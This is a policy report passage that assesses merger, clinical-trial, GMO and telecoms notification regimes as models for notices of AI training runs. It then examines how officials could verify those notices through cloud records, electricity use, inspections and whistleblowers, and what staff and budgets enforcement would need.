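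Under the current text of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, in the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days. During the wait, either agency can demand more documents, called a second request. The companies must then wait up to 30 more days after handing the documents over.

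Neither agency grants permission. If the waiting period ends and nobody has gone to court, the companies may complete the deal. The agencies can also challenge a merger afterwards, including one that was too small to report. The act therefore imposes a duty to notify and wait, and the power to stop a merger comes from other laws.

Congress raised the filing threshold in December 2000, in four pages of a 320-page spending bill (Morzenti, *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation*, 2023). Deals below about $10 million to $15 million had been exempt, depending on the target's assets. From February 2001, most deals below $50 million were exempt. Since 2005, the threshold has risen with the size of the economy. It reached $133.9 million in 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*, 2026).

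### Wollmann's test of the higher threshold

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann treated the change as a natural experiment. He found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. His data on more than 57,000 mergers completed between 1994 and 2011 came from a commercial database, and his counts of notices and investigations came from the agencies' reports.

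He compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies had to report throughout. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, because competitors had the most to fear from an investigation. The effect of the higher threshold is then

Effect = (ΔC₁ − ΔO₁) − (ΔC₂ − ΔO₂)

Here ΔC is the change in the yearly number of mergers between competitors, and ΔO is the change for other mergers. The subscript 1 marks newly exempt deals, and 2 marks deals that stayed reportable. The subtraction removes anything that affected all mergers alike, such as a recession, and anything that affected all small deals or all mergers between competitors.

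The table gives yearly averages from Wollmann's (2018) *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, which omits 2001. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still reportable, 1994–2000 | Still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
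| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The chance of an investigation fell by about 90% for the newly exempt deals and hardly changed for the others, even though the agencies had the same legal power over both groups.

The agencies also don't seem to have found another way to spot the smaller deals. Before 2001, about 25 of the 160 investigations a year began without a notice. Afterwards, about 12 a year did. Both figures are approximate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count and doubled it to allow for the FTC.

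Total mergers fell in both groups, so the rise in mergers between competitors is relative to the number predicted from the comparison groups. Wollmann estimates 324 extra mergers a year. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that more than $50 billion of output was affected over ten years.

The estimate depends on which deals and companies are included. In the appendix, leaving out deals above $150 million, which makes the two groups more alike, lowers it to 235 a year. Leaving out software companies gives 241. In both versions, competitors' mergers were still a fifth to a quarter more common than they would otherwise have been.

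Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. If that is right, competitors went ahead with mergers that a reporting requirement would have deterred, and the agencies also lost the chance to examine deals that companies were already planning.

### Criticism and later studies

Stapp, who wrote on competition policy for the blog Truth on the Market, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes the suggestion that they did harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, but these codes are often far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code might never compete for a customer. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases examined in earlier research, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

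Some of the extra mergers may also have made companies more efficient, and the agencies could have used the time they saved on other cases. Wollmann wrote that his results did not show which threshold was best. The data also could not show much about blocked mergers, which averaged 13 a year before the change and 9 after it.

Morzenti's figures give some support to the idea that Congress exempted the less worrying deals. Between 2000 and 2002, notifications fell by 70% but second requests fell by only half, so the notices that disappeared had been less likely than average to lead to a second request. But among deals that companies still had to report, the share that led to a second request fell from 5% to 3%. That doesn't suggest the agencies used the time they saved to examine larger deals more closely.

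Wollmann answers Stapp's first two objections in later research on kidney dialysis, though only for that industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a nearby clinic, which makes the real markets easy to identify. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on the quality of care. *How to Get Away with Merger* follows about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report around half of them.

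The FTC required a sale of clinics in close to 90% of reportable acquisitions that would have left a local market highly concentrated. The rate was near zero for exempt acquisitions, even when a single company ended up with the whole market. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

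Wollmann then used a model to estimate the effect of requiring companies to report every dialysis merger. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, and the estimated cost to the agencies was $10 million. The estimate leaves out companies' filing costs, and small deals are especially likely to matter in dialysis. Wollmann expects similar results in other industries but has not shown them. *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) covers the whole economy and finds that the 2001 change was associated with more same-industry and repeat acquisitions, particularly in services.

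#### Deals just below the line

Companies also adjusted their deals to avoid notification. Wollmann did not look for this in his first study, partly because the act forbids it and partly because buyers like round numbers. In his data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, which would have hidden any other pattern around that figure.

In a 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, the accounting researchers Kepler, Naiker and Stewart described an unusual number of deals just below the reporting threshold. They used data up to 2019, when the threshold changed every year and was no longer a round number. The cluster moved with the threshold each year, and it did not appear among hotel and real estate deals, which never had to be reported. Their journal article of the same title puts the excess at about 40%.

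Buyers in these deals paid a lower premium and were more likely to keep the acquired company's chief executive. In retail, prices rose after such deals. Many of the deals included payments tied to the acquired company's later performance, which gave the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. AI developers have similar freedom when they estimate compute, so some clustering below a compute threshold is likely.

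Mergers far below the notification threshold can still harm competition. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption is based on the assumption that small mergers are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Wollmann points out that a local dialysis market might consist of two clinics worth only $3 million to $5 million each. If one buys the other, no competition is left.

#### Less information from other sources

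Exempt companies also revealed less to the public. Wollmann's 2019 study had to leave out the roughly 60% of mergers in his database that have no published price. He returned to them in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023). Before 2001, the numbers of deals with and without published prices rose and fell together. By 2011, deals without published prices had grown nearly 50% relative to the others, with mergers between competitors again rising fastest.

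The companies had a good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement could alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) found that telling investors about a merger increased the antitrust risk. It estimated that undisclosed mergers by listed US companies totalled $2.3 trillion between 2002 and 2016.

This matters for any plan to replace AI notices with public information, because a developer just below a raised threshold would have one more reason not to publish how much compute it used if it knew that officials were searching for large models.

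The agencies could still ask about past deals. In February 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose ten years of acquisitions that they had not been required to report, and it published its findings 18 months later. The order produced a lot of information, but up to a decade late, and only from companies the FTC already had in mind.

Some European authorities have less power than the American ones over deals below their thresholds. According to comments by ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the French competition authority has noticed a growing number of important mergers escaping review because the target had little revenue, and has been looking for ways to examine them. The European Commission can review such a deal at a member state's request, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the state must have power over the deal under its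 own law.

Some legislatures have since required more merger notification. Australia made it compulsory in 2026, after years of leaving the decision to companies, and Washington, California and Colorado have introduced requirements that cover all industries.

#### What the merger record implies for AI notices

The American experiment removed notices but left the legal standard unchanged, so it is good evidence that a power to intervene loses much of its value if officials don't know where to use it. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below its compute threshold could lose value for the same reason.

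Wollmann's results are not evidence that notices would work without a standard behind them. Competitors held back from mergers because they expected the agencies to find out and go to court. If every merger had been legal, a duty to report would have given them no reason to hold back. Supporters of separate AI thresholds can cite these results to defend the notice, but critics can respond that much of its effect came from the rules it helped to enforce.

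### Two routes for clinical trials in Australia

Australia lets most sponsors of clinical trials choose between notifying the government, under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, and applying for its approval, under the Clinical Trial Approval scheme. Both schemes cover only trials of "unapproved" products, meaning those the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has not cleared for the use in question.

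Class 4 biologicals are the highest-risk class of products made from human or animal cells and tissues. According to the TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme*, trials of these products must use the approval route rather than notification unless earlier clinical evidence supports the product or a comparable foreign regulator has approved a similar trial. For all other products, the sponsor chooses the route, and the ethics committee that must approve the trial decides whether it agrees with that choice. The committee mainly considers whether it has the scientific expertise to judge the product's safety.

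On the notification route, the sponsor must submit the form and pay the fee before the trial starts, according to *Clinical Trial Notification*, guidance from CAHS, a Western Australian health service. The TGA does not evaluate the product first. It can inspect trials on either route, according to its *Clinical trials*, and Australian law also lets it stop a trial in the public interest. The TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) form user guide* (2024) says an overseas company cannot be the sponsor, so every trial has a responsible party within reach of the Australian authorities.

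Nearly all sponsors use the notification route, and the industry promotes Australia as a place where early trials can start quickly, which suggests that the design reduces delay. Its effect on safety is much harder to judge. Sponsors and committees send the more difficult products to the TGA, so a comparison of injuries on the two routes would mostly reflect differences between the products.

Australia's notification route still requires approval, but from a local committee instead of the regulator. The committee examines the trial and can refuse it before the regulator is notified. This review protects patients, and an AI law that copied only the notice would leave it out. To include it, the law would need outside evaluators who could prevent a training run from starting, which is a heavier duty than anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

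### Risk classes for genetically modified organisms

The EU's Directive 2009/41/EC covers the use of genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and other contained spaces. A laboratory assesses the risk of its planned work and assigns the work to one of four classes, and the class determines whether the laboratory needs consent. British regulations from 2014 use the same four classes.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do under the EU directive before it starts |
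|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority before it first uses the premises; later Class 1 work there needs no further notice |
| 2 | Low | Notify, then wait 45 days if the premises are new to this class of work; otherwise start at once |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Notify and wait for written consent, which can take 45 days in premises with an earlier consent for that class and 90 days elsewhere |

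Of the three designs, this one comes closest to having separate thresholds. People doing low-risk work notify the authority, and only riskier work needs permission. After receiving a notice, the authority can ask for more information, change the work's conditions or class, and suspend or end it.

Safety requirements also apply below Class 3. Even Class 1 work needs basic containment, and the measures become stricter with each class. In the lower classes, notice replaces consent but not the duty to contain the organisms. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the arrangement in which containment and incident reporting apply from 10^25 FLOP and only the expensive tests are delayed until 10^26.

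The weak point is that laboratories classify their own work. A laboratory unsure which of two classes applies must use the stricter protection unless the authority agrees to less. Officials can check the classification of Class 2 work because they receive notice of it. But laboratories do not have to notify them of new Class 1 projects at premises already registered, so if a laboratory wrongly places a project in Class 1, officials may find the mistake only during an inspection.

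Licensing a laboratory does not guarantee that it will contain the viruses it handles. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a research site in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The laboratories there held government licences issued under separate rules on animal diseases. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the drains. The authorities knew about the work and had approved it, but they had not made sure that anyone repaired the pipes. One accident cannot show whether licensing works better than notice, but it does show why inspections matter under both.

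### General authorisation in European telecoms

European countries once required many telecoms companies to get individual licences. The EU's Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced most of these with a general authorisation, under which any company may offer a network or service if it follows the published conditions. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 keeps this system.

A national regulator may ask companies to notify it before they start, but cannot make them wait for a decision. The code also limits the notice to the company's identity and contact details, a short description of the service and the expected starting date. A regulator that asked for more at this stage would break EU law. This limit prevents the kind of gradual expansion that could turn an AI notice into an application for approval.

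Companies still need individual rights to use radio frequencies or telephone numbers, because these are scarce. The regulator enforces general conditions, such as consumer protection and security, after a company starts providing services. It can demand information, investigate, impose fines and, after serious or repeated breaches, ban a company from providing services. If public safety faces an immediate and serious threat, it can take urgent temporary measures.

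The design removes the delay before entry almost by definition. But a country may choose not to require notice at all, and its regulator must then find small companies by other means and can miss some. Those companies still have legal duties, but officials can hardly check whether a company complies if they don't know it exists.

Telecoms also offers some evidence that governments can add requirements later, though these can take years to have their full effect. When the United Kingdom became worried about Chinese equipment in 5G networks, it passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which created new security duties and let ministers restrict particular suppliers. It did not have to bring back individual licences. But operators had already installed much of the equipment, and the government gave them until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

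### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI has far fewer companies and projects than any of these fields. Wollmann could detect a change because he had data on thousands of mergers a year. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a tenfold increase in the European threshold would have removed 38 models from its scope at the end of 2025. If officials had investigated those models at the same rates as the newly exempt mergers, investigations would have fallen from about three to fewer than one. Nobody could tell a change that small from chance, so a government that raised its threshold might never find out what it had missed.

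The small number of leading AI laboratories also makes them easier to track without notices. Officials can name most of them, whereas no agency could list every pair of companies considering a merger. Officials would therefore learn less from an AI notice than from a merger notice, except about newcomers and unannounced training runs.

The faster pace of change in AI is harder to allow for. The basic American merger threshold has risen about 2.7-fold in more than two decades. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases by that much in less than nine months. The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year, whereas a $50 million merger is no more dangerous if it happens ten years later. If a regulator waited for evidence as long as the merger studies took, it would be judging a threshold at which models had become more capable since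 it was set.

A merger does most of its damage after the companies combine, so a 30-day pause beforehand lets the agencies examine existing market shares and internal documents before that harm occurs. If an AI developer had to wait 30 days before training, officials could examine its plans and its security, but there would be no model to test. If the pause came at the end of training instead, a thief might already have stolen the model, or the model might have attacked an outside system during an evaluation.

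Contained work with modified organisms resembles AI training more closely in this respect, because the danger exists during the work and protection has to start on the first day. But a laboratory usually knows a good deal about an organism before modifying it and can choose a class on that basis, whereas a developer has only a forecast of what its model will be able to do. Under the directive, a laboratory must review its risk assessment if it learns something that changes the risk. An AI developer would have to do so repeatedly during a single run, and might need to move to a stricter class halfway through.

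## Whether a notice can be checked and acted on

A notice is useful only if the developer files it, officials check it, the developer answers their questions, and the government can act on the answers. Each step can fail. A new company may not know about the duty, and another may prefer to stay unnoticed. Officials may have nothing to compare the notice with. The developer may refuse to answer, or may give an alarming answer to an agency that has no power to act on it.

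### What a minimal notice would contain

Most of the parts of a short notice already appear in different laws and proposals. European telecoms companies give their identity, a description of the service and a starting date. Illinois asks developers for their significant owners and named contacts. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Combining these and adding a location gives a form with six entries.

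| Entry | Why officials need it |
|---|---|
| Developer and its owners | To know who is responsible, and whether companies with the same owner are sharing one project |
| Location of each data centre, and who operates it | To find the records, electricity meter and building that could confirm the notice |
| Start date | To ask questions and arrange tests while the run is still under way |
| Expected compute and how the developer calculated it | To see which thresholds the run will pass, and to check the arithmetic |
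| Security contact | To warn the developer of a theft, or reach someone who can stop the run |
| Updates when plans change | To keep the other entries accurate |

The law would have to define which changes developers must report, or they would send either constant corrections or none. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the law could require an update when expected compute rises by more than that. The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would then have to send an update if its plans grew beyond about 4.7 × 10^25. It would also have to report a new location, or a start date that moved by more than, say, two weeks.

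The form leaves out the model's design, training data and test results. Officials can ask for these later if they have a reason to, and leaving them out reduces the harm to the developer if the form leaks.

The law also has to specify which operations count, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Without one, a developer and an auditor could honestly reach different totals from the same records.

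### Finding wrong figures and missing notices

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical check on developers' compute figures or on whether they had disclosed every run. Missing notices are a harder problem than doubtful figures, because officials can ask for the records behind a figure they doubt but have no reason to ask about a run that nobody has reported. To find unreported runs, they need information from someone other than the developer.

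The study rates 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. It rates cloud companies' records, rough monitoring of electricity use and physical inspection as usable now, and devices that measure compute inside the chip as still needing years of research. The ratings are based on a review of published work, not new tests.

#### Clusters and cloud customers

Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. A list of these clusters shows where a large training run could take place. Officials could compare the list with the notices and ask the owner of any cluster without a matching notice what the cluster was being used for.

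The order's threshold was too high for a government to find all runs of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster at the threshold would finish one in about three days at 40% utilisation. To list every cluster that could complete such a run within 90 days, a government would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, which is about 3,200 chips like those in the example. The list would include many clusters that only serve customers or run scientific simulations.

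Cloud companies can identify the customer as well as the cluster. The order called for American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this in January 2024. Because these duties applied only to foreign customers, they would not have revealed an American startup's training run. A notification law would need similar checks on domestic customers and their ultimate owners.

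The study describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A chip like those in the example would need at least 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If a provider set its warning at 2.8 million chip-hours, the example developer would trigger it after about a week, 11 days before the run passed the threshold. The provider could then remind the customer to notify, which would help companies unaware of the duty.

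However, a customer that rented 320 chips for a year to run a chatbot would trigger the same warning. Software that detects training from patterns of power and network use could remove some of these false alarms. It has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would find 19 of the runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

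A developer could also split its work among several providers or countries so that none of them saw the total. Providers would have to share information to detect this.

#### Power, inspections and chips

A developer that owns its data centre leaves no cloud records, but it still uses electricity, which its supplier can measure. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If each of the 16,000 chips in the example accounted for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the run would use about 540,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 times as much. An electricity supplier would almost certainly notice this, but it couldn't tell whether the power was used for training, climate modelling or other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

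Inspectors could count the chips at a site to work out the maximum compute available there. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff time, so it suits a few doubtful cases better than routine checks. Checking a chip's location remotely would cost less. One method measures how quickly the chip responds to signals from servers in known places. Its developers estimate that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

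Measuring a run's compute from the chips themselves would settle more doubts. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software might be able to tamper with them. According to one estimate cited in the study, more secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use, so if work began in January 2027, regulators could not rely on them before mid-2032.

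A domestic notice law can probably manage without such meters. The study recommends different levels of security for different adversaries. For companies trying to avoid reporting, it's enough to make concealment more expensive than compliance. A foreign government trying to evade a treaty would put much more effort into it, and the least developed mechanisms are mainly for that case.

#### Whistleblowers

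Employees may know about a training run that does not appear in any outside record. California's SB 53 protects employees who report their company because they reasonably believe it is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger. But California does not require developers to give notice of training runs, so an employee who revealed a secret run would have to rely on the danger it posed. If the law required notice, failing to give it would be a violation, which an employee could report without judging the model's risks.

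The EU has opened a confidential tool for tech workers to report violations, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would better protect employees who report legal violations, security weaknesses or dangers to the public. Neither would help if only a few people knew a training run's total compute and none of them wanted to come forward.

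### From single runs to a company's total compute

Several proposals from 2026 would have developers report on much more than single training runs. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for companies to publish how they divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress. They argue that the public interest in this information outweighs companies' commercial concerns, but they would keep disclosure voluntary.

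Two bills in Congress would require reports on some of what companies do with models before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Officials could learn from these reports about a dangerous use of AI that involved no large training run, but only after the model existed.

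Dean and Larsen's proposed company-wide log would go further. Each entry would list the type of chip, the hours used, who was responsible, and the code or model involved. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the work by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. To expose mislabelled work, the company would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classed as not improving its models' capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define.

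In their example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, and 19% to serving customers. A company with the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips has about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, so with this split it would use 1.1 billion for capability research. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run takes 25 million chip-hours, or 1.4% of the total. If the government heard only about that run, it would know very little about how the company was improving its models.

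The log would still be a poor substitute for notices. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable applies to all the company's compute, it could amount to 105 million chip-hours, enough for four runs like the example. The log also records work already done, so officials couldn't use it to learn about a planned run.

The single run is a much better unit for a startup. If its only cluster had 16,000 chips, the example run would occupy all of them for 65 days, so a log would add little to the notice. A legislature could require notices from every developer above the threshold and full accounts only from the largest companies. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

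### Powers to follow up

The European Commission has most of the powers it would need to follow up a notice. It can request information, evaluate models, impose fines and order developers to correct faults, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if officials have a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

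The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

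The second set shows that officials will pursue companies that stay silent. But anyone can see when a company with a model on the market hasn't published a summary, while a failure to give notice of a training run isn't publicly visible. Officials would first need a cluster report, a cloud record or a whistleblower to discover it.

#### Penalties for silence

Under the AI Act, even a startup without revenue risks a fine of up to €15 million if it fails to notify, about a third of the $50 million cost of the example run. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught and would then pay the maximum, its expected fine would be €1.5 million, far more than the cost of filling in a form for 20 hours.

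On these figures, a company would gain little by hiding a run to avoid the form. It might gain more if the notice automatically led to expensive tests, or if the company didn't trust officials to keep the notice secret.

#### Acting before the run ends

Officials would have to work quickly to act before the run ends. Suppose the developer of the 65-day run files its notice two weeks before training begins. Officials spend those two weeks checking it, then give the developer 14 days to answer their questions. The answers arrive on day 14 of training, four days before the run passes 10^25 FLOP. With a 30-day deadline, as in the American reporting rule proposed in 2024, the answers would arrive just before the halfway point. Either way, officials would have time to order a test of the partly trained model or an inspection of its security.

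If the law raised the threshold for safety requirements, the regulator would also need a quick way to restore them for a particular run. A statute could let officials apply them to a named developer for 90 days if they gave reasons the developer could challenge in court. Training could continue unless officials intervened, so this would not be a licence. The EU's power to designate individual models is similar but has no fixed time limit.

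Such a power would make the higher threshold less predictable. A startup that had budgeted only for a notice might have to pay for tests. The law could reduce this risk by listing the grounds for an order, such as evidence of weak security or test results from a similar model. A regulator that could act only after new legislation would be more predictable, but the run in the example would have finished long before the legislature voted.

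### Staff and budgets

Published counts of the European unit that supervises advanced models differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 people, and tportal gives 37. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports an official answer of more than 40, out of over 140 in the whole office. Associated Press wrote in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which may refer to the same unit. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 supervisors by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

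The American testing body CAISI has had a budget of $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a pending bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million and has previously suggested a staff of 184.

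The number of notices would be small by comparison. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers worldwide will release about 40 models a year above 10^25 FLOP between 2026 and 2028. The table estimates the work for a regulator that received one notice per model. The hours are invented, except the 2,000 for a set of tests, which is the figure used earlier for a developer. A staff-year is 1,600 hours.

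| Task | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and check notices | 40 | 16 | 640 | 0.4 |
| Question selected developers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Test selected models | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| Look for unreported runs | Continuous | Not applicable | 3,200 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 14,840 | 9.3 |

The total is about a quarter of the European unit's staff. If each American employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the work would also take about a quarter of CAISI's budget. Both bodies have other work, so neither could easily spare that much. Tests account for two-thirds of the hours. Officials could check 300 notices in about three staff-years, so a lower notification threshold would strain a regulator much less than a few extra tests would.

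The forecasts count released models, so they leave out runs that developers abandon or keep for internal use. They also don't cover whether regulators have staff with the skills to check notices. Someone who can judge a developer's security or test a partly trained model could earn far more at an AI company, and the European unit has had trouble hiring. It also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

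CAISI is in a weaker position because nobody in the federal government or the leading companies is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the Commerce Department's directive took the model offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). More money would let it read and test more, but only a law or a clear order could make other agencies take account of its findings.

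In Europe, the risk is that officials will overlook unfamiliar companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wanted the Commission to use its powers early. Touzet urged regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for expensive tests, but officials already know these companies best. A notice is most useful when it comes from a company officials have never heard of, so the law could require officials to review every notice within two weeks. Based on the figures in the table, this would take less than half of one employee's time.
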